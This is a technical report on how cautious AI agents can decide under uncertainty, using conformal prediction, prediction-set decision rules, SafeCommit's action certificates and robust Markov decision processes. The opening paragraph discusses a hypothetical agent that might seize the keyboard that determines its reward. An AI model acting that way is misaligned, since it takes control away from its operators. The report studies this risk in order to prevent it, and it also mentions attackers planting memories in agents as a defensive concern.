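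Anyone who wants a useful agent at that level must rely on less formal arguments. In one of Cohen's examples, an agent has two hypotheses about its reward. It could depend on how satisfied the agent's operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gives enough weight to the second hypothesis might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that retains both would expect this to displease the operators, so it would have little reason to try. Cohen thinks a much lower $\beta$ would be enough here than the theorem requires to prevent human extinction. But he and Hutter say that arguments for danger deserve more weight than reassuring ones, and that they haven't settled the matter.

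## Acting only when an action is safe in every retained world

The pessimistic Bayesian agent uses posterior weights to decide which worlds to guard against, so a poor prior can make it drop the true one. An agent can instead use a record of earlier cases in which someone later found out the truth. From this record, *conformal prediction* builds a set of retained worlds that is guaranteed to contain the true one at least a chosen fraction of the time. The agent can then act only if the action is safe in every world in the set.

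### Scoring worlds against past cases

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the common version of the method, *split conformal prediction*. It needs a *nonconformity score*, a number for how badly a world fits the evidence. One option is to take any model that gives probabilities to the worlds and use one minus the probability of the world in question. The agent chooses a miss rate $\alpha$ and then does the following:

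1. It takes $n$ past cases that played no part in building the model, and computes the score of the true world in each.
2. It sorts these scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold $\kappa$, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
3. In the new case, it keeps every world whose score is at most $\kappa$.

Suppose the agent has a record of 99 directories and sets $\alpha=0.05$, so that $k=95$. If the 95th smallest score is 0.93, the agent keeps every world with a model probability of at least 0.07. It keeps both worlds when the model's probability of "shared" is 0.1, and drops "shared" when that probability is 0.03.

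The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. The true world in the new case also has a score, though the agent doesn't know which one it is. Suppose the $n+1$ cases are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise this probability. A score among the $k$ smallest is at most $\kappa$, so the agent keeps the true world. If $\mathcal W$ is the set of retained worlds and $w^*$ is the true one,

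$$P(w^*\in\mathcal W)\;\ge\;\frac{k}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

The argument doesn't depend on the model being accurate. A bad model gives high scores to many true worlds, which raises the threshold and makes the agent keep more worlds, but coverage stays at 95%. Coverage also stays at 95% when the worlds are divided more finely. One of the guardrails that Bengio and colleagues studied could drop "shared" altogether if someone split it into ten worlds, one for each possible owner. A conformal threshold adjusts to the split, provided the agent scores the past cases under the same division.

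A short record limits how small $\alpha$ can be. If $\alpha$ is less than $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is larger than $n$, and the agent must keep every world. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 past cases, and a 0.1% miss rate requires at least 999.

### Coverage as an average over cases

Suppose that 3% of directories are shared and the rest are temporary. An agent that always retains only the possibility that a directory is temporary has 97% coverage, but it deletes the contents of every shared directory it encounters. Hullman and colleagues note that coverage can be too high for some kinds of case and too low for others, and that it is occasionally misread in applied papers as a statement about the individual case. No method can guarantee coverage in each case without assumptions about how the data arise.

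The agent can get a guarantee for shared directories by calibrating on them separately. It computes a threshold for "shared" from past shared directories only, and then keeps "shared" as a possibility for at least 95% of the directories that are shared. This requires at least 19 past shared directories. If 3% of directories are shared, the agent needs a record of about 630 directories to have that many.

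Exchangeability can also fail. New cases stop resembling the old ones if an attacker starts mislabelling directories or people change how they use the computer. Exchangeability also commonly fails when the steps of one job are treated as separate cases, because each step depends on the ones before it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, met this problem with a robot arm that plays the block-stacking game Jenga. The robot predicts the results of its actions with a learned model, and they wanted an uncertainty threshold above which it should stop trusting the predictions. Because steps within a run are dependent, they calibrated on whole runs, each of which contributes one score. When the model's uncertainty about a predicted step is above the threshold, the robot treats that step as a failure to avoid, and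 a fallback policy can take over before the robot gets there. This still assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones.

### From a set of worlds to an action

A set of retained worlds doesn't determine an action. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) ask what kind of agent loses nothing by basing its choice on such a set. Their agent wants a guarantee that its utility will be at least some floor with probability $1-\alpha$, and wants the floor to be as high as possible on average. It chooses a policy $a(x)$ and a floor $\nu(x)$ for each possible body of evidence $x$:

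$$\max_{a,\nu}\;\mathbb E[\nu(X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(u(a(X),w^*)\ge\nu(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent whose objective is value-at-risk, averaged over the cases it meets, does best by building suitable sets with coverage $1-\alpha$ and applying maximin inside them.

Half of the proof shows that maximin gives a valid guarantee. Suppose the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility over the worlds in the set, and let $\nu(x)$ be that utility. The set contains the true world with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the agent's utility is at least $\nu(x)$.

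The other half shows that no other method does better. Take any policy and floor that satisfy the constraint, even ones that someone computed with full knowledge of the probabilities. For each $x$, collect the worlds in which the policy reaches its floor:

$$C(x)=\{w:\;u(a(x),w)\ge\nu(x)\}$$

The true world is in this set exactly when the utility reaches the floor, so the set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. The action $a(x)$ reaches $\nu(x)$ in every world in the set, so the best worst-case utility over the set is at least $\nu(x)$. An agent that applies maximin to these sets therefore matches the original policy.

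Kiyani and colleagues also consider an agent that receives its sets from someone else and knows only their coverage. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, maximin inside the set is the agent's best policy against the least favorable distribution that fits the coverage guarantee.

When the agent can design the sets, it should use its permitted misses where they raise the floor most. Suppose half of its directories have a 2% chance of being shared, the other half have an 8% chance, and the agent may miss 5% of the time. Because coverage is an average, the agent can drop "shared" in both groups, miss 5% of the time overall, and claim a floor of +10 everywhere. If it applied the 5% limit to each directory separately, it would keep "shared" in the second group and leave those files alone. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best allocation uses a single number, the same in every case, to set how much the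 floor must rise to justify a given loss of coverage. Each time the agent drops "shared", it raises its floor from 0 to 10 and uses up $p$ of its permitted misses, so it starts with the directories where $p$ is smallest. Their algorithm, *Risk-Averse Calibration*, estimates this number from a predictive model and a record of past cases, and its coverage holds even if the model is wrong.

This agent has the usual weakness of value-at-risk: it ignores the size of any loss that falls outside the guarantee.

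Hullman and colleagues also object that a set does not show which of its members are more credible. If the agent keeps both worlds at $p=0.1$ and at $p=0.8$, it leaves the files alone in both cases, whereas an averaging agent would move them at $p=0.1$ and expect to gain 4.9. An agent with trustworthy probabilities therefore loses useful information by reducing them to a set. But Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use a set to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

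### Counting the losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, extend the theory to an agent that minimizes its expected loss. Coverage leaves up to $\alpha$ of the probability outside the set, and the agent doesn't know where it lies. Let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be the worst loss from action $a$ inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ the worst loss outside it. The least favorable distribution puts $1-\alpha$ on the worst world inside and $\alpha$ on the worst world outside, if that one is worse. The expected loss is then

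$$L(a)=\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\{\ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a),\,0\}$$

and the agent chooses the action with the smallest $L(a)$. Suppose it has kept only "temporary" at $\alpha=0.05$, and measure each loss as the shortfall from +10, the best utility in the table.

| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside | $L(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 110 | 5.5 |
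| Move | 4 | 15 | 4.55 |
| Leave | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent moves the files, whereas maximin over the same set of worlds deletes them. With only two worlds, the calculation is the same as averaging with $p=0.05$, the highest probability of "shared" that the coverage guarantee allows. If destroying a shared directory had a utility of −1,000, $L(\text{delete})$ would rise to 50.5, so this agent does respond to the stakes.

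The theorem behind this rule assumes that coverage holds in each individual case, which no method can guarantee in general. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to ordinary conformal sets anyway and test how well it works. In one experiment, a model classified chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and the agent chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Doing nothing for a sick patient had a loss of 9 or 10. With these losses, the new rule and Risk-Averse Calibration had similar worst-case risk. The new rule had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer of the worst mistakes.

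Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten. The losses of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as $\alpha$ grew. The new rule's losses stayed stable, and it made almost none of the worst mistakes. This difference follows from the formula. If the set contains only "normal", doing nothing has no loss inside the set and a loss of up to 100 outside it, so $L=100\alpha$. Further testing has a loss of 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise, so $L=6$. The new rule therefore selects testing once $\alpha$ is above 0.06, while maximin inside the set selects doing nothing at every $\alpha$.

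An agent with a safe fallback can also limit its expected loss with a simpler rule. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) study a decision-maker who receives a recommended action and an upper bound on its loss that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. All losses lie between 0 and 1, and the fallback has a known loss $C$. If she follows the recommendation only when the bound is at most $C$, and otherwise takes the fallback, her expected loss is at most $C+\alpha(1-C)$. This is because she loses at most $C$ when the bound holds, and at most 1 when it fails, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

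In the directory case with $\alpha=0.05$, an agent that deletes the files only when the bound permits it, and otherwise leaves them, has an expected utility of at least −5, which is 5% of the loss of 100. If the possible loss were a million, the guarantee would be −50,000, so the choice of $\alpha$ has to depend on the worst loss.

### SafeCommit's certificate

In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) build a rule of this kind for software agents that use a large language model, keep a memory of earlier work and act through tools. They worry that such an agent may act on a memory that is outdated or planted by an attacker. The SafeCommit controller sits between the agent's reasoning and its tools, and releases an action only if it passes a test.

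In their example, someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and then send a note saying the job is done. The agent's memory contains a path to the files and an email address. In one possible world, both are still correct. In another, the path now leads to shared results, so deleting the files is unsafe but sending the note is safe. In a third, the address is wrong, so sending the note is unsafe. If the controller retains all three worlds, it can release neither action.

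To apply the test, the controller needs a *safety map*, which lists the safe actions $\Gamma(w)$ in each world $w$. For each candidate action it collects the retained worlds in which the action is unsafe:

$$\mathcal U(a)=\{w\in\mathcal W:\;a\notin\Gamma(w)\}$$

The action has a *certificate* if $\mathcal U(a)$ is empty. If several actions have certificates, the controller picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for side effects.

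If the true world is among the retained worlds, an action with a certificate is safe in it. So the agent can commit to an unsafe action only if the true world is not among them, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

This test treats safety as yes or no, so it can be more permissive than maximin. Suppose an action is safe in the directory case if nobody permanently loses any work. Moving the files is then certified whatever $p$ is, while a maximin agent that retained both worlds would leave them alone. If "safe" instead means no worse than leaving the files alone, moving them fails the test in the shared world. Akewar and Ranjan want the safety map to be independent of the model that proposes the actions, because an error in the map can certify a harmful action even when the controller has retained the true world.

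To build its retained set, the controller lists candidate worlds, with help from the language model if necessary, and removes those that contradict hard evidence. It then scores the rest for old or doubtful sources, internal conflicts, disagreement with recent tool results and conflicts with policy, and applies a conformal threshold. Finally, it merges worlds in which the same candidate actions are safe. For example, "shared within the team" and "shared outside it" become one world if deletion is unsafe in both and the same other actions are safe in both. Merging can't change which actions have certificates, because the test only uses these safety judgments. It also lets the controller work with only the facts that affect whether an action is safe, rather than a complete description of the computer.

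When the record of past cases is too short, SafeCommit's formula uses the largest past score as the threshold, whereas Hullman and colleagues would keep every world. With ten past cases and $\alpha=0.05$, SafeCommit's version guarantees only 10/11 coverage, or about 91%. Another problem is that an empty set of worlds certifies every action, since it contains no world in which the action is unsafe. A coverage guarantee doesn't rule out empty sets. Andrews and Chen mention a trivial set that is empty with probability $\alpha$ and contains every possibility otherwise, and its coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$. A controller should therefore treat an empty set as a reason not to act, but SafeCommit's published pseudocode lacks this check.

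### Probes and fallbacks

If no action has a certificate, the controller looks for a *probe*, such as reading a file's metadata, checking a permission or doing a dry run. It values a probe by how much it would reduce the weight of the worlds that block an action:

$$\Delta(a,q)=\mathbb E_y\big[\mu(\mathcal U(a))-\mu(\mathcal U^{y,q}(a))\big]$$

Here $q$ is the probe, $y$ is its result, $\mathcal U^{y,q}(a)$ is the set of blocking worlds that remain afterwards, and $\mu$ adds up their weights. For each probe, the controller takes the largest reduction in this total weight for any action and divides it by the probe's cost. It then chooses the probe with the highest ratio.

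Suppose that deletion is the only candidate action and that "temporary" has a weight of 0.9 and "shared" 0.1. Checking who owns the files would show which is true. With probability 0.9 the check removes "shared" and reduces the blocking weight from 0.1 to 0, and with probability 0.1 the blocking weight stays at 0.1, so the expected reduction is 0.09. Checking the size of the files gives an expected reduction of 0 if file sizes don't differ between the two kinds of directory. This measure works only if the weights stay fixed. If the controller rescaled them to sum to 1 after each result, the blocking weight would rise to 1 whenever the directory was shared, and the expected reduction would be 0 for every probe. The measure is narrower than the general value of information because it counts only progress towards a certificate.

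The controller commits as soon as any candidate action has a certificate. If moving the files is a candidate that counts as safe in both worlds, the controller moves them at once, even though an easy ownership check might have let it delete them and gain 4 more points.

When no probe is worth running, or the budget for probes runs out, the controller falls back. It can wait if new evidence is likely to arrive, refer the decision to someone with the authority to approve it, or decline to act if no action seems safe. The proof doesn't cover harm from falling back. For example, if a faulty program is filling the disk, the computer fails while the controller waits, even though the controller has taken no unsafe action.

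### Results in a simulator

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator where they always know the true world. Each episode has three to six candidate worlds, three possible actions and a score for every world. The episodes come from four families: out-of-date records, conflicting records, records planted by an attacker, and permissions that have changed. False worlds can receive deceptively good scores. The probes are yes-or-no checks that never give a wrong answer. For each of ten random seeds, they used 2,000 episodes to set the threshold and another 4,000 for testing, with $\alpha=0.05$ and at most two probes per episode.

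| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-scoring world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Fall back when the top scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Probe one retained world at random, then act on the best remaining | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

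Without probes, SafeCommit is safe largely because it does not act in more than half of the episodes. It completes 95.1% of tasks with one probe and 97.4% with two, and does no better with four. Random probing reduces unsafe actions to 4.8% without any certificate, so much of the improvement over acting on the best-scoring world comes from probing before acting. The certificate and the better choice of probes roughly halve the remaining unsafe actions.

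The percentages of unsafe actions are shares of all episodes, as in the theorem. Without probes, SafeCommit acted in 47.2% of episodes, and 2.5% of all episodes ended in an unsafe action. So about 5.3% of its released actions were unsafe, which is more than $\alpha$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but someone who reviews only the released actions may expect at most 5% of them to be unsafe. An agent that acts in a tenth of its cases could satisfy the theorem even if half of its actions were unsafe.

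The rate also varied between families, with SafeCommit acting unsafely in 1.2% of the episodes with out-of-date records and 3.9% of those with planted records. An attacker who planted more records would raise the overall rate and make the new cases unlike those used to set the threshold.

All these results assume that the true world is on the list of candidates. Let $\beta$ be the probability that it isn't. Calibration can't restore a world that nobody proposed, so the bound becomes

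$$P(\text{unsafe action})\;\le\;\beta+(1-\beta)\alpha\;\le\;\alpha+\beta$$

This separates two kinds of error. A record of past cases can help to control $\alpha$, but someone has to estimate $\beta$ by checking which dangerous worlds the list leaves out. Akewar and Ranjan tested this by deliberately omitting the true world:

| True world omitted | Unsafe actions | Bound $\alpha+\beta$ | Fallbacks |
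|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0% |

The last column is the most worrying because it shows that the controller never fell back, even when the true world was missing in a tenth of the episodes. A wrong action could still be safe in every remaining world, so the controller had no reason to fall back. If the other episodes had the usual unsafe rate of 2.6%, about three quarters of the episodes with the true world missing led to an unsafe action.

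Akewar and Ranjan present the simulator as a check that the mechanism works, not as evidence about deployed agents. They wrote the safety labels by hand, but a real controller would have to work out from messy evidence which worlds are possible and which actions are safe in them. The experiment also doesn't estimate $\beta$ for an actual language model that proposes its own list of worlds.

### Stopping when the set looks good

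SafeCommit's proof assumes that coverage holds when the agent stops probing and acts. But the agent chooses when to stop, and does so as soon as some action is safe in every retained world, so 95% coverage at every fixed step is not enough.

Suppose a directory is shared, and the agent rescores both worlds after each of ten noisy checks. Each time, it has a 0.05 probability of dropping the "shared" world, independently of the other checks, and it deletes the files as soon as it does. The probability that it deletes them at some point is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. In practice the scores would rely on much of the same evidence, so the probability would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

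The simulator couldn't reveal this problem because its probes never gave wrong answers, so more probing couldn't eliminate the true world. This fits the nearly constant rate of unsafe actions, which was 2.5% without probes and 2.6% with up to four.

One repair is to calibrate at the moment of stopping. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a system that recognizes objects in 3D scans and can stop before using all its steps. The designers run the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, on each past case and record the true answer's score at the point where the system stopped. If the past and new cases are exchangeable and the procedure is fixed, these final scores are exchangeable too, so the ordinary rank argument applies without a correction for repeated looks.

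SafeCommit would need an extra step because its stopping point depends on the threshold, which would now depend on the stopping points. The designers could use a provisional threshold to decide when to stop, then compute a final threshold from the scores at those points. If the final set of retained worlds still contained one in which the action was unsafe, the agent would fall back. The designers would also need past cases in which they could replay the probes.

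The record of past cases can create a similar problem. An operator may keep adding cases and deploy the agent as soon as its sets look small enough. In *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove that coverage holds at every stopping time the operator could choose only if the lowest coverage reached at any time averages at least $1-\alpha$. Ordinary split conformal prediction fails this test. In simulated streams of 100,000 observations with a 90% target, its lowest coverage averaged 83.8%. Their method uses a more cautious threshold at each step, and its lowest coverage averaged 89.0%. It requires the observations to be independent draws from the same distribution.

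### Many commitments

Even when the guarantee for each action holds exactly, the risk builds up over many actions. If an agent makes 20 independent commitments and each has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. At the 2.6% rate that SafeCommit achieved in the simulator, the chance is about 41%. The failures may not be independent. If the agent's list always leaves out the same dangerous world, the agent could make the same mistake in all 20 cases. With a 5% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would then be lower, but the expected number of failures would still be one.

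Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge this and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the commitments. For a total of 5% over 20 commitments, each gets 0.25%. The failure probabilities then add up to at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. But the agent needs at least 399 past cases for a miss rate of 0.25%, and it will keep more worlds and need more probes. If the number of commitments is unknown, the agent can allow $0.05/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th, since these amounts never add up to more than 0.05. The 20th commitment then gets about 0.012%, which requires 8,399 past cases.

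These budgets still depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that if the distribution can change in unknown ways, no method that gives bounded prediction sets can guarantee coverage at every step. The agent must choose its set before seeing the outcome, and a sudden change can put the outcome outside the set. With a finite list of worlds, the agent can be sure of retaining the true one only if it keeps the whole list and the true world is on it.

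An agent can still control its average miss rate. *Adaptive conformal inference*, a method by Gibbs and Candès, adjusts the miss rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha=\gamma=0.05$, a miss at the first step lowers the next miss rate from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the next set much larger. Each success raises the rate by 0.0025. However the distribution changes, the fraction of misses over $\tau$ cases is at most $\alpha+(\alpha+\gamma)/(\gamma\tau)$. With these settings, the limit is 15% after 20 cases and 5.2% after 1,000.

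Fang strengthens this by having the agent count extra misses in advance, as a reserve against bad luck and slow adjustment. With high probability, the average of the true miss probabilities then stays at or below $\alpha$ at every moment. The agent must find out after each case whether its set missed, which may be difficult if it never hears from the owners of the files. An average of 5% over 1,000 directories still allows 50 misses, and the larger sets that follow a miss don't help anyone whose files the agent has already deleted.

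## Staying cautious over many steps

An agent on a long job chooses again after every result, often with new evidence. Maxmin expected utility judges an action by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors. This report has so far applied it only to single choices. For a job with many steps, the agent's designer must also decide whether the worst case can change between steps, and whether the agent should keep to its original plan when new evidence arrives.

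### Robust Markov decision processes

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent sees the current state but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a set $\mathcal P$. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over that set. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. The modern theory dates from two 2005 papers, *Robust Dynamic Programming* by Garud Iyengar and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Writers often describe the problem as a game against *nature*, an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities in $\mathcal P$ that are worst for the agent.

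A Bellman equation defines the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it. The worst-case version, as Grand-Clément (2026) presents it in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, is

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a \pi_s(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\mathcal P_s$ is the set of possible transition probabilities out of $s$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

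The set often consists of intervals. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to an action with two possible results. It leads to a good state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to a bad state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two probabilities must add up to 1 and the bad state's is at most 0.4, so the good state's probability is 0.6 in the worst case, not 0.5.

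An agent can estimate such intervals from data and divide its permitted error among them, as it would divide a risk budget among many commitments. If the intervals together contain the true transition probabilities with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case value over those intervals.

### A fresh worst case at each state

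The equation takes a separate minimum at each state. This is valid only if the choice of transitions out of one state doesn't restrict the choice at any other. A set of transition models with this property is called *rectangular*. The name fits because a rectangle contains every combination of its permitted horizontal and vertical coordinates.

Rectangularity makes planning tractable because nature's best choices in different states never conflict. Once the agent fixes its policy, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the permitted transition probabilities. The agent can start with any guess at the values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 passes.

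How much the agent can guarantee depends on when nature has to choose. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent keeps returning to a fork with two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best returns it can guarantee are:

| What nature may do | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Fix the good action once and tell the agent | 4.74 |
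| Fix the good action once, in secret | 4.29 |
| Choose again at each visit, before the agent acts | 2.37 |
| Choose again at each visit, after seeing the agent's action | 0 |

If the good action is fixed, the agent can pick at random on its first visit, see where it ends up, and be right every time after. If nature can choose the good action again at each visit, the last result is no evidence about the next one, and the agent can do no better than pick at random each time.

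Now suppose neither action is fully reliable. One leads to the good state with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$, where $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The guaranteed return is 2.37 even if $q$ never changes, because $q$ could be fixed at 1/2, where both actions are equally likely to lead to the good state and there is nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if a rectangular set is closed and convex, some optimal policy ignores the past.

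But learning can still help. Suppose an agent picks at random on its first visit, then sticks with that action if it led to the good state and otherwise switches for good. This agent also guarantees 2.37. If $q$ is in fact 0.9, it reaches the good state on 82% of its later visits, compared with 50% for an agent that always tosses a coin. The worst-case criterion ranks the two agents equally because their guarantees are the same.

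This can lose the agent a lot of utility over a long job. Suppose an agent clears a new directory every day and believes that between 1% and 20% of them are shared. It moves the files each time, which has an expected utility of at least 3.8. After 1,000 days, it has found only 20 shared directories. If the rate is fixed, it is probably close to 2%, where deleting has an expected utility of 7.8 and moving has 5.78. But if the rate can change arbitrarily every day, the record is no evidence about tomorrow's rate, and the agent keeps moving the files.

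Rectangularity also allows a single hidden fact to take different values in different states. Suppose the agent can move the files and then send a notice to everyone who has used the directory. The notice prompts people to make an overdue backup if the directory is shared, but wastes a little of their time if it is temporary.

| Step | Temporary | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Move the files | +6 | −5 |
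| Send the notice | −1 | +7 |
| Total | +5 | +2 |

In both worlds, the plan scores higher than leaving the files alone. But under rectangular uncertainty, the directory can be shared while the agent moves the files and temporary when it sends the notice, for a total of −6. The agent therefore leaves the files where they are, to avoid a sequence of events that can't happen in either world.

Whether this is too pessimistic depends on the kind of uncertainty. Badings and colleagues distinguish *stationary* uncertainty, in which one true model applies throughout, from *time-varying* uncertainty, in which an adversary picks a model at every step. If an attacker can change the directory's status between the two steps, −6 is a possible result and the agent is right to guard against it.

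### Planning for one fixed world

An agent can avoid this pessimism by using a set that links the states, so that "shared" in one state means "shared" in all of them. The worst-case Bellman equation can't represent the link, because it uses only the transitions that are possible at each state separately. Applying it repeatedly instead gives the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one.

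Solving the original problem can be much harder. Badings and colleagues report that planning takes polynomial time for suitable rectangular sets. Without rectangularity, they report, it is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that the general problem is strongly NP-hard even when the set is convex.

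Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and others, that amounts to imagining a traveler who moves among $n$ towns along one-way roads. The traveler scores a point on each visit to the starting town, and nature chooses the probability of taking each road to keep the score low. The probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, like those of the roads out of it, so nature's choices in different towns are linked. The average time to return to the start is then at most $n$ steps. Nature does best if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if some round trip visits every town once. A method that always computes nature's best choice could therefore also decide whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

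The difficulty remains even when only a few worlds are possible. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance across just two fixed sets of transition probabilities is NP-hard in general. An agent that knows only that a directory is either "temporary" or "shared" could face this problem on a long enough job, although many cases will be easy.

One could look for uncertainty sets that link the states and still allow step-by-step planning. Grand-Clément (2024) studied such sets in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* and concluded that using them doesn't really change how policies are evaluated.

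### Evidence that widens the range

Updating a set of priors can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose someone independently tosses a fair coin and a coin whose chance $q$ of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. You don't see either result, but you learn that they match.

Before the news, your probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1/2, whatever $q$ is. Both coins land heads with probability $q/2$ and both land tails with probability $(1-q)/2$, so the probability of a match is 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

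$$P(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{q/2}{1/2}=q$$

Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for the fair coin could be too. If you had learned that the coins didn't match, the probability would be $1-q$, which has the same range. The range gets wider whichever way the evidence turns out, which is called *dilation*.

The result can be defended, because once you know that the coins match, a question about the fair coin is also a question about the other coin, about which you know almost nothing. But a person with a single prior that treats heads and tails alike for the unknown coin would consider the news irrelevant and keep a probability of 1/2 for the fair coin.

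Dilation can change what an agent does. Suppose it has a complete record showing that 10% of directories are shared, so it plans to move the files, with an expected utility of 4.9. Someone has also labelled each directory "temporary" or "shared". The labels are right with probability $q$ in both kinds of directory, and the agent knows nothing about $q$. If it reads the label "shared", its new $p$ is

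$$\frac{0.1q}{0.1q+0.9(1-q)}$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if it reads "temporary". An agent that updates every prior in the set and then applies maxmin expected utility will leave the files alone after reading either label. Before reading, it valued its plan at 4.9, and it expects to get 0 afterwards. It would therefore do better, by its own standard, not to read the label, and would even give up nearly 4.9 points to avoid seeing it.

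Economists call such an agent *dynamically inconsistent*. It makes a plan for everything it might learn, but after learning one of those things, it prefers to depart from the plan. The bettor who declined to hear whether the ball was yellow had the same problem.

The reversal happens because the agent uses a different worst case for each label. After reading "shared", it plans as if the labels are always right, and after reading "temporary", it plans as if they are always wrong, but these can't both be true. The agent is combining worst cases from different possible worlds, as happens in models with rectangular uncertainty.

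### Recursive priors and plans made in advance

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a remedy that requires the set of priors to be rectangular from the beginning, which means it contains every combination of a possible probability for the next piece of evidence with possible beliefs after each result. An agent with such *recursive* priors can plan backwards from the last step and never wants to abandon its plan.

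In the label case, the enlarged set has to include a distribution under which the directory is certainly shared, whatever its label. The agent's initial $p$ therefore also ranges from 0 to 1, even though its complete record shows 10%, and it leaves the files alone from the start. Reading the label no longer makes its prospects worse, because its plan was already worth 0. If there had been no labels, the agent could have kept $p=0.1$ and moved the files.

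Recursive priors therefore achieve consistency by ignoring some of what the agent knows. This is easier to accept if the agent suspects that whoever writes the labels can adjust the labels' reliability to each case than if $q$ is a fixed number that nobody has measured.

The agent could instead choose a complete policy before seeing any evidence, judging each policy by its lowest expected utility over the original set, and then carry it out. Here the best policy is to move the files whatever the label says, which is worth 4.9 for every $q$. No policy can guarantee more, because at $q=1/2$ the labels contain no information. Reading the label does not make the agent worse off, since its policy can ignore what the label says.

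Committing to a policy in advance handles the fixed world correctly, but an agent that simply updates its priors will break the commitment as soon as it reads the label, unless its designers prevent it. The agent also has to compare policies for the whole job before it starts, which is NP-hard without rectangularity.

### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, changes the update instead. It is meant to let an agent choose step by step and still act as it would have planned in advance.

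Bayes' rule rescales each prior separately, which loses two facts that mattered to the original plan: how probable each prior made the evidence, and how well the agent would have done if the evidence had been different. Infra-Bayesianism keeps both. Its sets contain pairs $(m,b)$. The first entry, $m$, is a list of weights for the worlds, like probabilities except that their total may be below 1. The number $b$ is utility already accounted for in cases that did not occur. The agent scores an action by

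$$\min_{(m,b)}\Big[\,b+\sum_w m(w)\,u(a,w)\Big]$$

When evidence arrives, the agent removes the weight of everything the evidence rules out. It multiplies that weight by the utility its policy would have earned there, and adds the result to $b$. It then rescales all the pairs by the same amounts, which doesn't change how it ranks the actions.

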